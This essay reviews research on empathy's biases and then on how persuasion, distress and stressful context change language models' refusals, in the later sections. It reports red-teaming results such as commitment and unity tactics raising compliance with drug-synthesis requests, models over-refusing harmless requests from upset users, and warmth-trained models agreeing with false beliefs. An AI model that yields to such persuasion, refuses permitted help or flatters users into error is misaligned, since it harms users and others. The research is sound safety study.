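In Buffone and Poulin's first study, 69 students recalled a conflict between someone they cared about and another person. They rated how sympathetic they had felt and how much emotional harm the conflict had done, and reported whether they had confronted the other person. Buffone and Poulin concluded that empathy predicted aggression when the friend was in distress. Farsides (2015), in *Can empathy foster baseless aggression?*, found in the detailed results that this link was not statistically significant.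 The significant result was that more sympathetic students confronted the other person less when the friend had come to little harm. "Confronting" could also mean calling the police, and 43 of the 69 students had not confronted anyone.

The second study was an experiment in which 162 students each read a letter from another student who was short of money after buying a car. The writer was frightened about this in some letters and not much bothered in others. The researchers asked half the readers of each letter to imagine the writer's feelings and the rest to be objective. They then told the participants that the writer would compete against a third student in a maths contest for $20, and that the study was about how pain affects mental performance. The participants chose how much hot sauce the rival would be given. The table shows the average dose in teaspoons, calculated from the scores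 in Farsides by assuming that the lowest score meant no sauce.

| | Writer frightened about money | Writer not much bothered |
|---|---|---|
| Participants imagined the writer's feelings | 1.85 | 1.46 |
| Participants stayed objective | 1.29 | 1.82 |

When the writer was frightened, participants who imagined the writer's feelings gave over half a teaspoon more sauce than those who stayed objective. But participants who stayed objective about an untroubled writer gave almost as much as those who imagined a frightened writer's feelings, though they had the least reason to take sides. The result therefore depends at least as much on the low dose from those who stayed objective about a frightened writer (bottom left of the table) as on the high dose above it. Participants also gave some of the sauce simply because the researchers had asked them to.

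Farsides adds that participants may have been trying to help a poor student win rather than to hurt the rival. Poulin gives a similar explanation in University at Buffalo's *Can love make us mean?* (2014), where he says that the behaviour is not about anger or feeling personally threatened. The motive affects whether to call the behaviour aggression, but the rival's mouth would have burned in either case.

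Buffone and Poulin also tested participants' saliva for three variants in the receptor genes for oxytocin and vasopressin, hormones involved in caring for others. For two of the three, they reported that the effect of empathy depended on which version a person carried. According to PsyPost, one of these results was that people with two short copies of a vasopressin-receptor gene showed less aggression.

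This was a candidate-gene study, in which researchers choose a gene because its biology seems relevant and compare people with different versions of it. Such studies were popular at the time, but geneticists now distrust them. Whole-genome studies of very large groups have found that a single common variant usually has a tiny effect on behaviour, far too small for a study of 162 people to detect. A statistically significant result in a small study is therefore quite likely to be a fluke, especially if the researchers could have tried several variants and measures. Detecting an effect that depends on a gene, empathy and distress together requires even more people. In the first study, only 16 students carried one version of the oxytocin-receptor variant, so dividing them by high or low empathy and high or low distress leaves about four in each group.

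Nobody appears to have published a larger replication of the hot-sauce experiment, so the evidence that sympathy makes people aggressive is still much weaker than the evidence that it makes them unfair.

### Sympathy for one's own side

Outside the laboratory, people often feel for a member of one group and harm a member of an opposing group. In the football experiment that Paul Bloom describes, fans could also spare the other man some pain by taking it themselves, and they were more willing to do this for a supporter of their own team. The researchers linked this difference to the fans' brain responses, according to Scientific American's *Can Empathic Concern Actually Increase Political Polarization?*.

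In work published in 2017, Emile Bruneau, Mina Cikara and Rebecca Saxe studied Americans' attitudes to Arabs, Hungarians' attitudes to refugees and Greeks' attitudes to Germans. In all three cases, people were less willing to let the other group come to harm if they had more empathy for it, and more willing if they had more empathy for their own group. Both patterns remained after the researchers accounted for people's general concern for others. These are associations, so they don't prove that empathy for one's own group makes people more willing to let another group come to harm.

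The political scientists Elizabeth Simas, Scott Clifford and Justin Kirkland found something similar among American voters. They surveyed 1,000 people in 2016 and estimated that those with the highest possible score for empathic concern were 27 percentage points more likely than those with the lowest to give the opposing party the worst possible rating. But the high scorers were also 32 points more likely to say they wouldn't mind at all if a relative married one of its supporters or a neighbour put up its campaign sign.

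Simas and her colleagues then gave 1,232 students a news story in which protesters shut down a speech and one of them struck a bystander who had come to listen. The party the speaker attacked differed between versions of the story. Students who scored well above average for concern were more in favour of silencing a speaker from the other side (3.77 on a seven-point scale) than one from their own (3.22). They were also more likely to find the bystander's injury at least slightly funny when the speaker was an opponent (68 per cent, against 54). Less concerned students responded much the same to both speakers. The researchers found no such pattern in students' sympathy for the bystander or in how severely they wanted to punish the protesters.

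Gillissen, Rooduijn and Schumacher (2024), in *Empathic Concern and Perspective-Taking Have Opposite Effects on Affective Polarization*, repeated this work in the Netherlands. Among 1,258 voters, those with more empathic concern again disliked opposing parties more. In the experiment, which had 438 students, those with more concern were no more biased about whom to silence than those with less, and the sample was too small for a good test of amusement at the injury. Students who most often tried to see things from others' point of view showed no bias.

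Other evidence suggests that cognitive empathy is not the remedy, despite that last result. Allamong and Peterson (2021), in *Screw Those Guys*, measured how well people interpret others' emotions. Dolan (2021), in *Heightened empathy might exacerbate political polarization rather than mitigate it*, reports that the partisans who were better at this felt less sympathy for a suffering person whose situation clashed with their politics. Perhaps whether people consider an opponent's point of view matters more than how skilled they are at it.

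### The incubator testimony

Propagandists can exploit group loyalty by showing people a victim and an enemy together. The best-known modern example began after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Within weeks, Kuwaiti officials and refugees were saying that Iraqi soldiers had taken premature babies out of incubators to steal the machines.

On 10 October a 15-year-old Kuwaiti who gave only her first name, Nayirah, spoke at a hearing of the Congressional Human Rights Caucus, a group of members of the US Congress. She said that while volunteering at al-Addan hospital she had seen armed soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them "on the cold floor to die". She added that she couldn't help thinking of her newborn nephew.

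The public relations company Hill & Knowlton organised the Kuwaiti side of the hearing, according to *Kuwait's "Stolen" Incubators* (1992), a report by the human rights organisation Middle East Watch. The company was working for Citizens for a Free Kuwait, which got about 95 per cent of its money from the Kuwaiti government. Press reports put the company's fees at $5.6 million between August and December 1990. Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States. Tom Lantos, a co-chairman of the caucus, knew this but kept it from the public. He later said he did so because her father wanted to protect her family and friends.

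President George H. W. Bush had mentioned the babies at a news conference the day before the hearing, but admitted, "I don't know how many of these tales can be authenticated." A week later he was telling audiences that soldiers had unplugged the oxygen from incubators holding 22 babies. Hurst's *The Rhetorical Strategy of George H. W. Bush* counts 47 occasions during the crisis when Bush referred to Iraqi abuses in Kuwait, more than half of them between mid-October and early December, and calls the incubators a favourite story.

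At the end of November a man who called himself a surgeon told the United Nations Security Council that he had supervised the burial of 120 newborn babies. He said he had buried 40 of them himself, after soldiers took them from incubators. Two days later the council authorised the use of force. In December Amnesty International quoted an anonymous source who put the number of deaths at 312. Seven US senators cited Nayirah's account in speeches supporting war.

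Investigators could visit the hospitals only after Iraq's defeat. In March 1991 Middle East Watch sent a team, which found about 25 incubators at al-Addan, as many as before the invasion. The director and doctors there said nothing like Nayirah's story had happened. At the main maternity hospital, staff had hidden some incubators from the Iraqis and could account for all of them. Records at one cemetery showed the burial of 30 infants on a single day in August, but 19 of those had died before the invasion. The "surgeon" was an orthodontist, who later admitted he didn't know where the babies he buried had come from. Amnesty sent its own investigators and found no reliable evidence for the story.

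The Kuwaiti government hired the investigation firm Kroll to look into the matter too. Nayirah told Kroll that she had been at the hospital for only a few minutes and had seen one baby outside an incubator, for no more than a moment.

Some Kuwaitis continued to support the story. Stars and Stripes (1992) reported that a medical student claimed to have seen an Iraqi pull seven infants from incubators at the maternity hospital, but staff who worked in its neonatal wards denied that anything like this had happened there. Babies did die during the occupation because nurses had fled and supplies had run short. Iraqi forces also killed hundreds of people in Kuwait and detained more than 10,000. Americans were therefore right to pity the Kuwaitis, even though the most famous reason for their pity was false.

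Iraq made the story hard to check by keeping independent investigators out. Kuwaiti health workers also told Middle East Watch that groups linked to their government in exile had asked them to keep quiet unless they would support the story. Yet a sceptic abroad could have noticed that Kuwait had about 200 incubators, so 312 babies could hardly have been in them at once. A Los Angeles Times (1991) article published as the war began pointed out that one large Los Angeles hospital had only 13 incubators.

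### Whether the story led to war

Politicians used Nayirah's story to argue for war, but it is much harder to show that the story changed anyone's mind. On 12 January 1991 the Senate authorised force by 52 votes to 47, and the motion would have failed if three supporters had voted the other way. Seven senators cited the babies, but this does not show that her testimony decided the vote, because a senator who has already chosen to support a war will look for the most moving reason to give in a speech. The evidence from Australia is slightly stronger. Middle East Watch says that several Labor senators reportedly changed their minds and gave the incubators as their reason, which gave the prime minister the majority he needed to join the coalition. These senators may also have had other reasons that they preferred not to mention.

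Opinion polls don't settle the matter. In August 1990, Gallup found that 78 per cent of Americans approved of sending troops to Saudi Arabia, but most opposed starting a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. In January 1991, Pew Research Center (1991) found that Americans favored using force, by 51 per cent to 42, if Iraq ignored the deadline for withdrawal. The questions were different, and between the two polls Americans had also heard about hostages, nuclear weapons and the United Nations resolution.

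Hurst found no sign that Bush's change of emphasis, from oil and international law to atrocities and hostages, had increased support for his policy. The political scientist John Mueller argues in *Policy and Opinion in the Gulf War* that public opinion influenced the media during the crisis rather than the other way round. A later Cato Institute paper that Mueller co-wrote describes the public as "not very manipulable" on such prominent issues. These findings concern the public as a whole and can't rule out an effect on a few legislators. It is also hard to know how much a false story added, because Kuwait's supporters had so many true ones to tell.

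The lie may have more clearly harmed people who report real atrocities. Middle East Watch says the affair drew attention away from what Iraqi forces actually did. It also recalls that false stories in the First World War, about German soldiers bayoneting Belgian babies, made people slower to believe the first reports of Nazi death camps.

Propagandists can now use fake images made with AI instead of a witness like Nayirah, who named a hospital that investigators could visit. Early in the war that began between Israel and Hamas in October 2023, AI-generated pictures of bloodied and abandoned babies in the ruins of Gaza spread online, including one of a baby crying amid wreckage. The Associated Press reported that people had viewed such images millions of times. As with the incubator story, how many people saw them reveals little about how many changed their minds. Many real children had died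 in Gaza by then, so the pictures were unnecessary, and they gave anyone who wanted to deny those deaths a fake to point to, as the videos of flooded tents did two years later.

### Sympathy for more people

Sympathy for victims has also helped to end atrocities. In 1904 the missionary Alice Seeley Harris photographed a Congolese man, Nsala, looking at the severed hand and foot of his small daughter, whom a rubber company's guards had killed. Campaigners showed the picture at public lectures in Britain and America, and in 1908 King Leopold II of Belgium gave up his personal rule over the Congo. Diplomats' reports and pressure from other governments also contributed, so the photograph's effect is as hard to measure as that of Nayirah's testimony.

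Sympathy for one person can also spread to others. In Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues' *Empathy and Attitudes* (1997), people who had felt empathy for a young woman with AIDS became more positive about people with AIDS in general, and those who had felt empathy for a homeless man became more positive about homeless people. But in those experiments, nobody had to lose anything for the woman or the man to benefit. Sheri's interview might well have made participants care more about all sick children while still leading them to put her first.

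Bruneau and his colleagues' results suggest trying to reduce conflict between groups by increasing sympathy for the other side, because more sympathy for one's own side could make the conflict worse. An American who felt for Iraqi conscripts as well as Kuwaiti babies might still have supported the war, since Kuwaitis were living under a brutal occupation. But that person would have had a reason to count the conscripts' deaths against the war, which Nayirah's story did nothing to encourage people to do.

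Wider sympathy would be harder to apply to a waiting list, because nobody can listen to every child on it. The charity could instead leave the decision to people who know each child's condition but have heard none of the interviews. Researchers could easily test wider sympathy by repeating Batson's experiment with a second interview, this one with the child at the top of the list, to see whether participants still moved Sheri ahead.

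## What emotional and persuasive appeals do to language models' refusals

Most of Batson's participants who imagined a sick child's feelings let her jump the queue, but ChatGPT would not in an informal trial. Researchers have since run hundreds of thousands of conversations to learn what makes models comply with requests that developers train them to refuse. Most of these experiments test persuasion in general, and only a few test appeals that express distress.

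In 2024 Yi Zeng and colleagues rewrote harmful requests using 40 persuasion techniques and achieved a success rate of up to 92 per cent against the models of the time (described in Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues, *FreakOut-LLM*, 2026).

### Seven principles of persuasion

Robert Cialdini, who argued against Batson that people help others to cheer themselves up, is better known for his seven principles of persuasion. He and six co-authors tested these principles on language models in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro et al., 2026). They used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which do some reasoning before they answer. Every request was for help making one of six controlled substances. For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar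 length, tone and context that didn't. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

The models complied with 35.3 per cent of the control prompts and 51.3 per cent of the persuasive ones. The table gives the averages for each principle. The last column shows how much the principle multiplied the odds of compliance.

| Principle | The idea, as applied to people | Control | With the principle | Odds multiplied by |
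|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | They stick to what they have already agreed to | 47% | 83% | 5.5 |
| Unity | They favour those who share an identity with them | 23% | 45% | 2.7 |
| Social proof | They do what others like them do | 57% | 76% | 2.4 |
| Authority | They defer to experts | 25% | 35% | 1.6 |
| Liking | They help those they like | 19% | 26% | 1.5 |
| Scarcity | They want what is about to run out | 54% | 63% | 1.5 |
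| Reciprocity | They return favours | 24% | 31% | 1.4 |

Over all the conversations, the chance of compliance was 0.353 without persuasion and 0.513 with it, an increase by a factor of 1.45. The odds of compliance, which are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, rose from 0.353 / 0.647 = 0.546 to 0.513 / 0.487 = 1.053, a factor of 1.93. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, therefore exaggerates slightly when it says that persuasion more than doubled the odds.

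Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. But the researchers had chosen substances that the models only sometimes refused to help with, which left plenty of room for wording to make a difference. A model that refuses a more dangerous request every time might still refuse it whatever the user says, so the 16-point increase can't be assumed to hold for the most dangerous requests.

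Some of the answers were also incomplete. The graders distinguished full compliance from partial compliance, in which a model named chemicals but left out details such as quantities. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) describes the GPT-5 mini results as shares of requests "not refused", which would count partial answers as compliance.

The control prompts were meant to contain no persuasion, yet average compliance with them ranged from 19 to 57 per cent, a wider gap than most of the principles produced. The wording of a request can evidently matter a great deal even when it isn't meant to persuade. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking of the principles.

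An earlier experiment by the same group, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), found a larger effect. Across 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, persuasion raised compliance from 33.3 to 72.0 per cent, multiplying the odds by about five. Newer models may well be harder to persuade, but the two experiments don't show by how much, because one of the two requests in the earlier experiment was only for the model to insult the user. In the later experiment, the models sometimes identified the tactic in their reasoning, as when one wrote, "The user is trying to butter me up."

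### Kinship without pity

Romance scammers use several of the seven principles when they ask for a small sum before a large one, send flowers, or invent a deadline, but none of the seven is a plea for pity. Commitment, which involves no emotion, had the biggest effect. In that case, the model had already granted an easier request in the same conversation.

Unity comes closest to an emotional appeal. In the 2026 experiment, the person asking was a stranger in one version of the prompt and a relative in the other. For one substance, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 6 per cent of the stranger's requests and 66 per cent of the relative's, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The grandparent scam also relies on a family tie, but it adds an emergency, which this prompt lacked. The prompt also had the model play a student in an imaginary scene, so the model may have been predicting how a student would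 treat a relative rather than being more lenient with its actual user.

The unity prompts in the 2025 experiment incidentally included something closer to an appeal to pity. In both versions, the user said that few people understood how they thought and felt, then asked GPT-4o mini for an insult. The model complied 2 per cent of the time, and 47 per cent of the time when the user also said that it did understand them and was like family. A bare request for the same insult, used as the control for another principle, succeeded 19 per cent of the time.

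The hint of loneliness seems to have made the model less willing to do what the user asked, as the safeguard view would predict. That reluctance is reasonable, because an insult might hurt a lonely person. But the result is only weak evidence about requests that would harm somebody else, and the prompts differed in other ways that could also explain the gap between 2 and 19 per cent.

To properly test how pity affects refusals, researchers would need to give models the same harmful request with a sad story, with an equally long but dull story, and with an unemotional form of persuasion. Meincke and colleagues tested only persuasion, and the experiments on distress partly cover the other two conditions.

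### Stressful stories

Kuznetsov and colleagues tested whether a frightening context weakens refusals even when it is unrelated to the request. They put short first-person stories into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Five stories were stressful, including a hurricane, a home invasion and a military ambush. Six were relaxing, and two were dull texts about parliaments and vacuum cleaners. Ten models each received 520 harmful requests after each story, and another model judged whether the answers clearly did what the requests asked.

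The requests succeeded 1.81 per cent of the time with no story, 1.58 per cent after the dull texts, 1.61 per cent after the relaxing stories and 2.61 per cent after the stressful ones.

Kuznetsov and colleagues report this rise, from 1.58 to 2.61 per cent, as a 65 per cent increase. In absolute terms, it is about one percentage point. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, about 26 succeeded after a stressful story, compared with 16 after a dull one. The relative increase sounds large because the starting rate was so low. In the experiment on persuasion, a smaller relative increase of 45 per cent amounted to 16 percentage points. Ten extra harmful answers per 1,000 requests could still matter to a company whose models receive many such requests, but someone who tells a model a stressful story before making one should expect it to refuse.

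The effect also differed between models. Stress tripled the success rate for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, from 1.25 to 3.77 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral Medium 3.1, Command R7B and Gemini 3 Flash also showed significant increases, while the other five models did not. Three of those five (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Phi-4) hardly changed, but they gave so few harmful answers in any condition that the experiment can't show they were immune. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the margin of error extends from stress halving the odds to raising them tenfold.

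The baseline comes from only two dull texts, so an unlucky choice could have lowered it. This is less likely because the relaxing stories led to almost the same success rate. Results for individual stories from the five models with publicly available weights also support a real difference. Success rates ranged from 2.85 to 4.54 per cent after different versions of the stressful stories, and from 1.96 to 3.04 per cent after the others.

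Even so, this is weak evidence about emotional appeals. Nobody in the experiment pleaded with the model, and the harmful request did not continue the story. The story was also in the system prompt, which the developer, not the user, writes on most services. The results are more relevant to developers who set up a model for emergencies or a crisis line, where its context would normally include frightening material.

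### Upset users with harmless requests

In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) used prompts closer to what an upset user might write. They put a first-person statement of emotion before each of 512 requests, some harmful and some harmless, without changing the request itself. They tested two small models on half of these pairs. The table shows the results.

| | Plain request | Emotional request |
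|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B refused a harmless request | 17.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-8B refused a harmless request | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B complied with a harmful request | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B complied with a harmful request | 1.6% | 0.5% |

Emotional wording made both Llama and Qwen refuse harmless requests more often. Llama refused only a handful more, but Qwen's refusals more than tripled. Emotional wording did not consistently change how often they refused harmful requests, which both models refused almost every time with or without it.

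This seems to conflict with the results on stressful stories, which affected both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. But Miao and colleagues' experiment was too small to detect such a slight effect. If a model complies with none of 128 harmful requests, its true compliance rate could be as high as about 2.3 per cent, since a model with that rate would refuse all 128 in about one test out of 20, so an increase of one percentage point could easily go unnoticed.

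Some of the models' answers to harmless emotional requests acknowledged the user's feelings and offered comfort but didn't answer the question. Miao and colleagues sorted the answers to 128 such requests by type and found that Llama had failed to give real help with 30 and Qwen with 18. They also found that emotional wording had shifted the models' internal activity towards the pattern that normally comes before a refusal. Undoing the average shift lowered refusals of harmless requests only to about 19 per cent in Llama and 18 per cent in Qwen. Pushing the activity back by 20 times the shift in Llama and 10 times in Qwen lowered them to 7.3 per cent in both models. After this stronger push, Llama still complied with no harmful requests, but Qwen's compliance rate rose from 0.5 to 2.1 per cent.

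This result fits poorly with the view that any response to suffering gives manipulators an opening. These two models did respond to signs of emotion, but mostly by becoming more guarded. A swindler would have gained no measurable advantage, and an honest person who mentioned being upset was less likely to get help. The result doesn't support the safeguard view either, because refusing a harmless request from someone in distress doesn't protect anybody.

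Larger models may respond differently. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) describes 900 sessions in which a distressed user asked Claude 4.6, GPT 5.4 or Grok 4.1 to recommend a luxury item as a way of gaining status. In one pattern, the model advised against the purchase, then agreed that the world is unkind and judges people by their possessions, and gave detailed help with buying the item. Developers don't train models to refuse shopping advice, so this doesn't show distress overcoming a safety rule. But the model does seem to have backed away from good advice when responding to a distressed user.

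### Language models as donors

Models that learn from human writing might also learn to favour a single victim. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) tested this on 16 models by adapting the experiments with Rokia and with the eight sick children. In the basic version, models gave an average of $4.06 out of an imaginary $5 to one identified victim and $3.79 to victims described by statistics. The 27-cent difference is about 0.22 standard deviations. Lee and Feeley found an average effect of about 0.10 in people, which later researchers corrected to almost nothing.

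The average hides large differences between models.

| Model | One identified victim | Statistical victims |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 |

GPT-5.2 clearly favoured the statistical victims. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a small difference that could be due to chance, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the full $5 every time.

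These results may partly reflect what the models had read about the original experiments. When Raiyan asked the models directly about the identifiable victim effect, they described it correctly about 94 per cent of the time. Some prompts also told the models to answer as a participant in a behavioural economics study. A model that predicts how such a participant would behave could reproduce the effect whether or not real people show it.

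Raiyan argues that the training which turns a text predictor into a chatbot strengthens the effect. The main evidence is that the effect in Llama 3 70B rose from 0.47 standard deviations before this training to 1.38 after it. But the gap in dollars between the two kinds of victim rose only from 86 to 99 cents. The standardised effect grew mainly because the trained model's answers varied less, so the training made the preference more predictable but may not have made it much stronger.

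Telling the models to think step by step about the donation widened the gap from 17 to 42 cents, while telling them to reason about lives saved per dollar removed it. Paul Bloom hopes that reasoning will correct biased sympathy, but these results suggest that it does so only when it addresses the right question. Teaching the models about the bias left their gifts to the identified victim unchanged and reduced their gifts to the statistical victims by about 18 cents. People who learned about the bias had instead given less to Rokia.

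The models also gave less on average as the number of victims grew, from $3.29 for one person to $2.38 for three million. When eight children were each fully described, the models gave the group the same amount as one child.

The claimed cause of a person's hardship can sway a model more than the person's race or gender. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models judge 600 invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, modelled on real GoFundMe campaigns. In some tests, a model divided $10,000 among several people. Models tended to favour people whose troubles had an outside cause, such as a redundancy, over people who had lost a job through drinking. The cause of hardship had several times as much effect as race or gender, and about ten times as much in some comparisons. When only the names differed, the models usually split the money equally. When other details also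 differed, making the test less obvious, the average gap between racial groups grew from $36 to $121.

People judge need in much the same way, so the models are not unusually easy to deceive. But a dishonest applicant to an automated grant scheme would gain more by inventing a misfortune that wasn't their fault than by using a different name. Claiming to be a victim may also improve how models rate a person's character. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), models rated the character of victims of a minor harm about 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale than the character of people nobody had harmed. This bias was generally at least as large as it is in people.

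### Why the wording makes a difference

Meincke and colleagues call these responses "parahuman", meaning that models respond to social influence much as people do, without having human experience. They suggest that models learn this from text in which people defer to experts, return favours and treat relatives better than strangers. They also suggest that human raters, who prefer polite and cooperative answers, may teach models to give way to social pressure.

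The first cause is ordinary text prediction. In most human writing, someone who has just answered one question will answer the next similar one, so a model that has already helped in a conversation is more likely to help again. This would explain why commitment had such a large effect. It can also explain the mixed results for distress, because people in novels and forum threads respond to an upset person in many ways, including giving in and offering comfort.

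If the second cause were the main one, making a model less eager to please should make it refuse more harmful requests. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested this on three Qwen models. Training the models on flattering answers made them more sycophantic. In some runs, the researchers also added an internal signal associated with sycophancy during training, so that the models could produce the flattering answers without learning to flatter as much. Once the researchers removed the signal, these models flattered users less than models trained without it.

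Compared with ordinary training, this method reduced sycophancy in the largest model by 62 per cent but increased refusals of plainly worded harmful requests by only about 2 per cent. In the smallest model, refusals fell. Adding unrelated signals sometimes increased refusals just as much, so the small gains may have had little to do with sycophancy.

The results were different when the researchers added a line urging the model to comply. Ordinary training on flattery had made the models much more likely to give in to this pressure, and the method restored about 95 per cent of the lost refusals in the largest model. That figure comes from a selected version of the model, so it is probably too high. Still, eagerness to please seems to better explain why models give in under pressure than why they answer a harmful request without it. A plea for pity is also a form of pressure, but Wang and colleagues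 didn't test one separately.

A third possibility is that upsetting text puts a model into something like an emotional state, which then affects its decisions. Researchers have found internal patterns that correspond to emotions and can alter a model's behaviour. Kuznetsov and colleagues gave five models standard questionnaires on anxiety, depression and stress, and the models tended to give more harmful answers after the stories that raised these scores most. But the scores were calculated from the probability a model assigned to each questionnaire answer after the story, and a story about an ambush makes anxious words more probable whether or not anything like anxiety is affecting the model's refusals.

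They also offer an explanation that doesn't involve emotional states. Developers may teach models to refuse mainly in calm, ordinary conversations, and the habit may not carry over fully to frightening ones. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because relaxing stories, such as a guided visit to a tropical beach, are also an odd way to introduce a harmful request, and they had no effect. Any explanation based on emotion has to account for why frightening stories slightly weakened refusals while users' own expressions of emotion strengthened them. The difference may be that users seemed vulnerable only when they expressed their own emotions, but no experiment has varied apparent vulnerability alone.

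### The newest models

If models had simply absorbed human habits, a technique that works on people should work on most models. In August 2026 Jordan tested this on nine models by asking for too much and then, after a refusal, asking for less. Romance scammers also use this technique. In Cialdini's original 1975 experiment, it raised people's agreement to the smaller request from 16.7 to 50 per cent.

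Jordan wrote 60 questions, each asking a model to name an institution of some kind that it considered guilty of a particular fault. The larger request was to rank all such institutions, present the ranking as objective truth, and insult anyone who disagreed. The table shows how often four of the models answered the smaller question.

| Model | Asked directly | Asked after refusing the larger request |
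|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

The technique worked on four of Anthropic's models and backfired on the fifth. It also backfired on the strongest OpenAI and Google models tested, and two smaller models showed no clear change. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were about equally willing to answer when asked directly, so the opposite effects don't come from one model being stricter to begin with. Jordan concludes that researchers have to test human persuasion techniques on each model family separately, which makes "parahuman" a doubtful description of language models in general.

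These questions asked only for opinions. Jordan also tried the technique on requests from public refusal benchmarks. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. The technique didn't significantly increase compliance in any of the six models tested, and Claude Opus 5 complied less often than when asked directly.

The results for newer models are therefore mixed but somewhat reassuring. Persuasion had a smaller effect on the 2026 models than on GPT-4o mini, and stressful stories hardly affected GPT-5 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5. But companies have released stronger models since August, and several of these experiments used small, cheap ones. A model that resists one technique may also not resist another. GPT-5 mini barely responded to Jordan's retreat from a larger request, but in Meincke and colleagues' experiment it complied about twice as often after granting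 an easier request (65.8 per cent, up from 32.7).

Models' refusals depended much more on what a request asked for than on any persuasion Jordan tried. Jordan took 265 requests for usable material that models had sometimes refused, none of them from the most harmful group, and rewrote each one to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time, without any flattery, pressure or sad story.

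## Whether building warmth or emotion into a model makes it easier to exploit

The persuasion experiments varied the users' messages but not the models. To test whether adding empathy makes a model easier to exploit, researchers have to change the model and send both versions the same messages. The closest experiment so far studied warmth training, which trains an existing model to answer in a caring, friendly style.

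### Five models retrained to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 3,667 replies to sound warmer without changing its meaning or facts. The new replies were more casual, sympathised more with the user and used words such as "we". The researchers then trained five models on them: GPT-4o itself, two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral Small and Qwen-32b. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

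The original and warm versions of each model then answered the same questions from four tests. The table shows how much warmth training raised the share of wrong answers, averaged over the five models.

| Test | Subject | Rise in wrong answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 |
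| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of the answers wrong, depending on the test. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the researchers estimated the average rise in the error rate at 7.4 percentage points. The abstract gives a higher figure of 10 to 30 points, which seems to describe the conditions in which warm models did worst.

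Ibrahim and colleagues also added short personal statements to the questions, such as the user saying they felt down. In some versions, the user suggested a wrong answer as well. The next table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals on these questions.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
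| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong answer that the user believed | 11.0 |
| A wrong answer and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger, happiness and closeness to the model made no significant difference. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. But sadness widened the gap between the two models even when the user hadn't suggested an answer, so a tendency to agree with users can't be the whole explanation.

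These results matter for fraud because a victim may ask a chatbot for a second opinion. A lonely woman who writes that she believes her American general is genuine is expressing a false belief and an emotion together, the combination on which the warm models did worst. However, none of the questions was about scams, and all five models date from 2024.

### Whether warmth caused the errors

Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers needed to show that the warmth was responsible. They trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct and unemotional. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals to 13 points below, depending on the model and condition. They were lower than the warm models' error rates throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 per cent of the comparisons.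 Warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in their error rate from 7.4 points to 7.0.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that this comparison is incomplete without models trained on the original replies, with no change of tone. They made the full comparison with three models and a larger set of 15,870 conversations. Average accuracy on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA fell by about 6 points whether the models were trained on the original replies or the warm ones. They conclude that the models lost accuracy because the training conversations were unlike the tests.

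That explanation has trouble with the cold models, which trained on the same conversations as the warm ones and lost little or nothing. Some of Shi and colleagues' own results also suggest that tone matters. When they simply instructed GPT-4o mini to be warm in every answer, without any retraining, its score on TriviaQA fell from 73 to 62 per cent. An instruction to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones gave the best score of all. (Tone didn't always do harm: the same instruction to be warm everywhere raised a small Llama model's score in mathematics from 39 to 65 per cent, perhaps because the long instruction also encouraged it to reason.)

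The researchers then built two versions of a smaller training set that resembled the tests. One was warm throughout. The other was direct about mathematics, firm with users who wanted agreement, professional about medicine and warm towards people who wanted emotional support. On a test of honesty under pressure, models trained on the warm version did worse in all three cases, scoring 27, 22 and 55 per cent against 42, 51 and 62. The firm replies presumably taught the models when to disagree as well as how to sound, so this comparison doesn't isolate tone either. But it suggests developers can avoid some of the damage by training a model to be warm only where warmth helps.

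### Whether warm models still refuse

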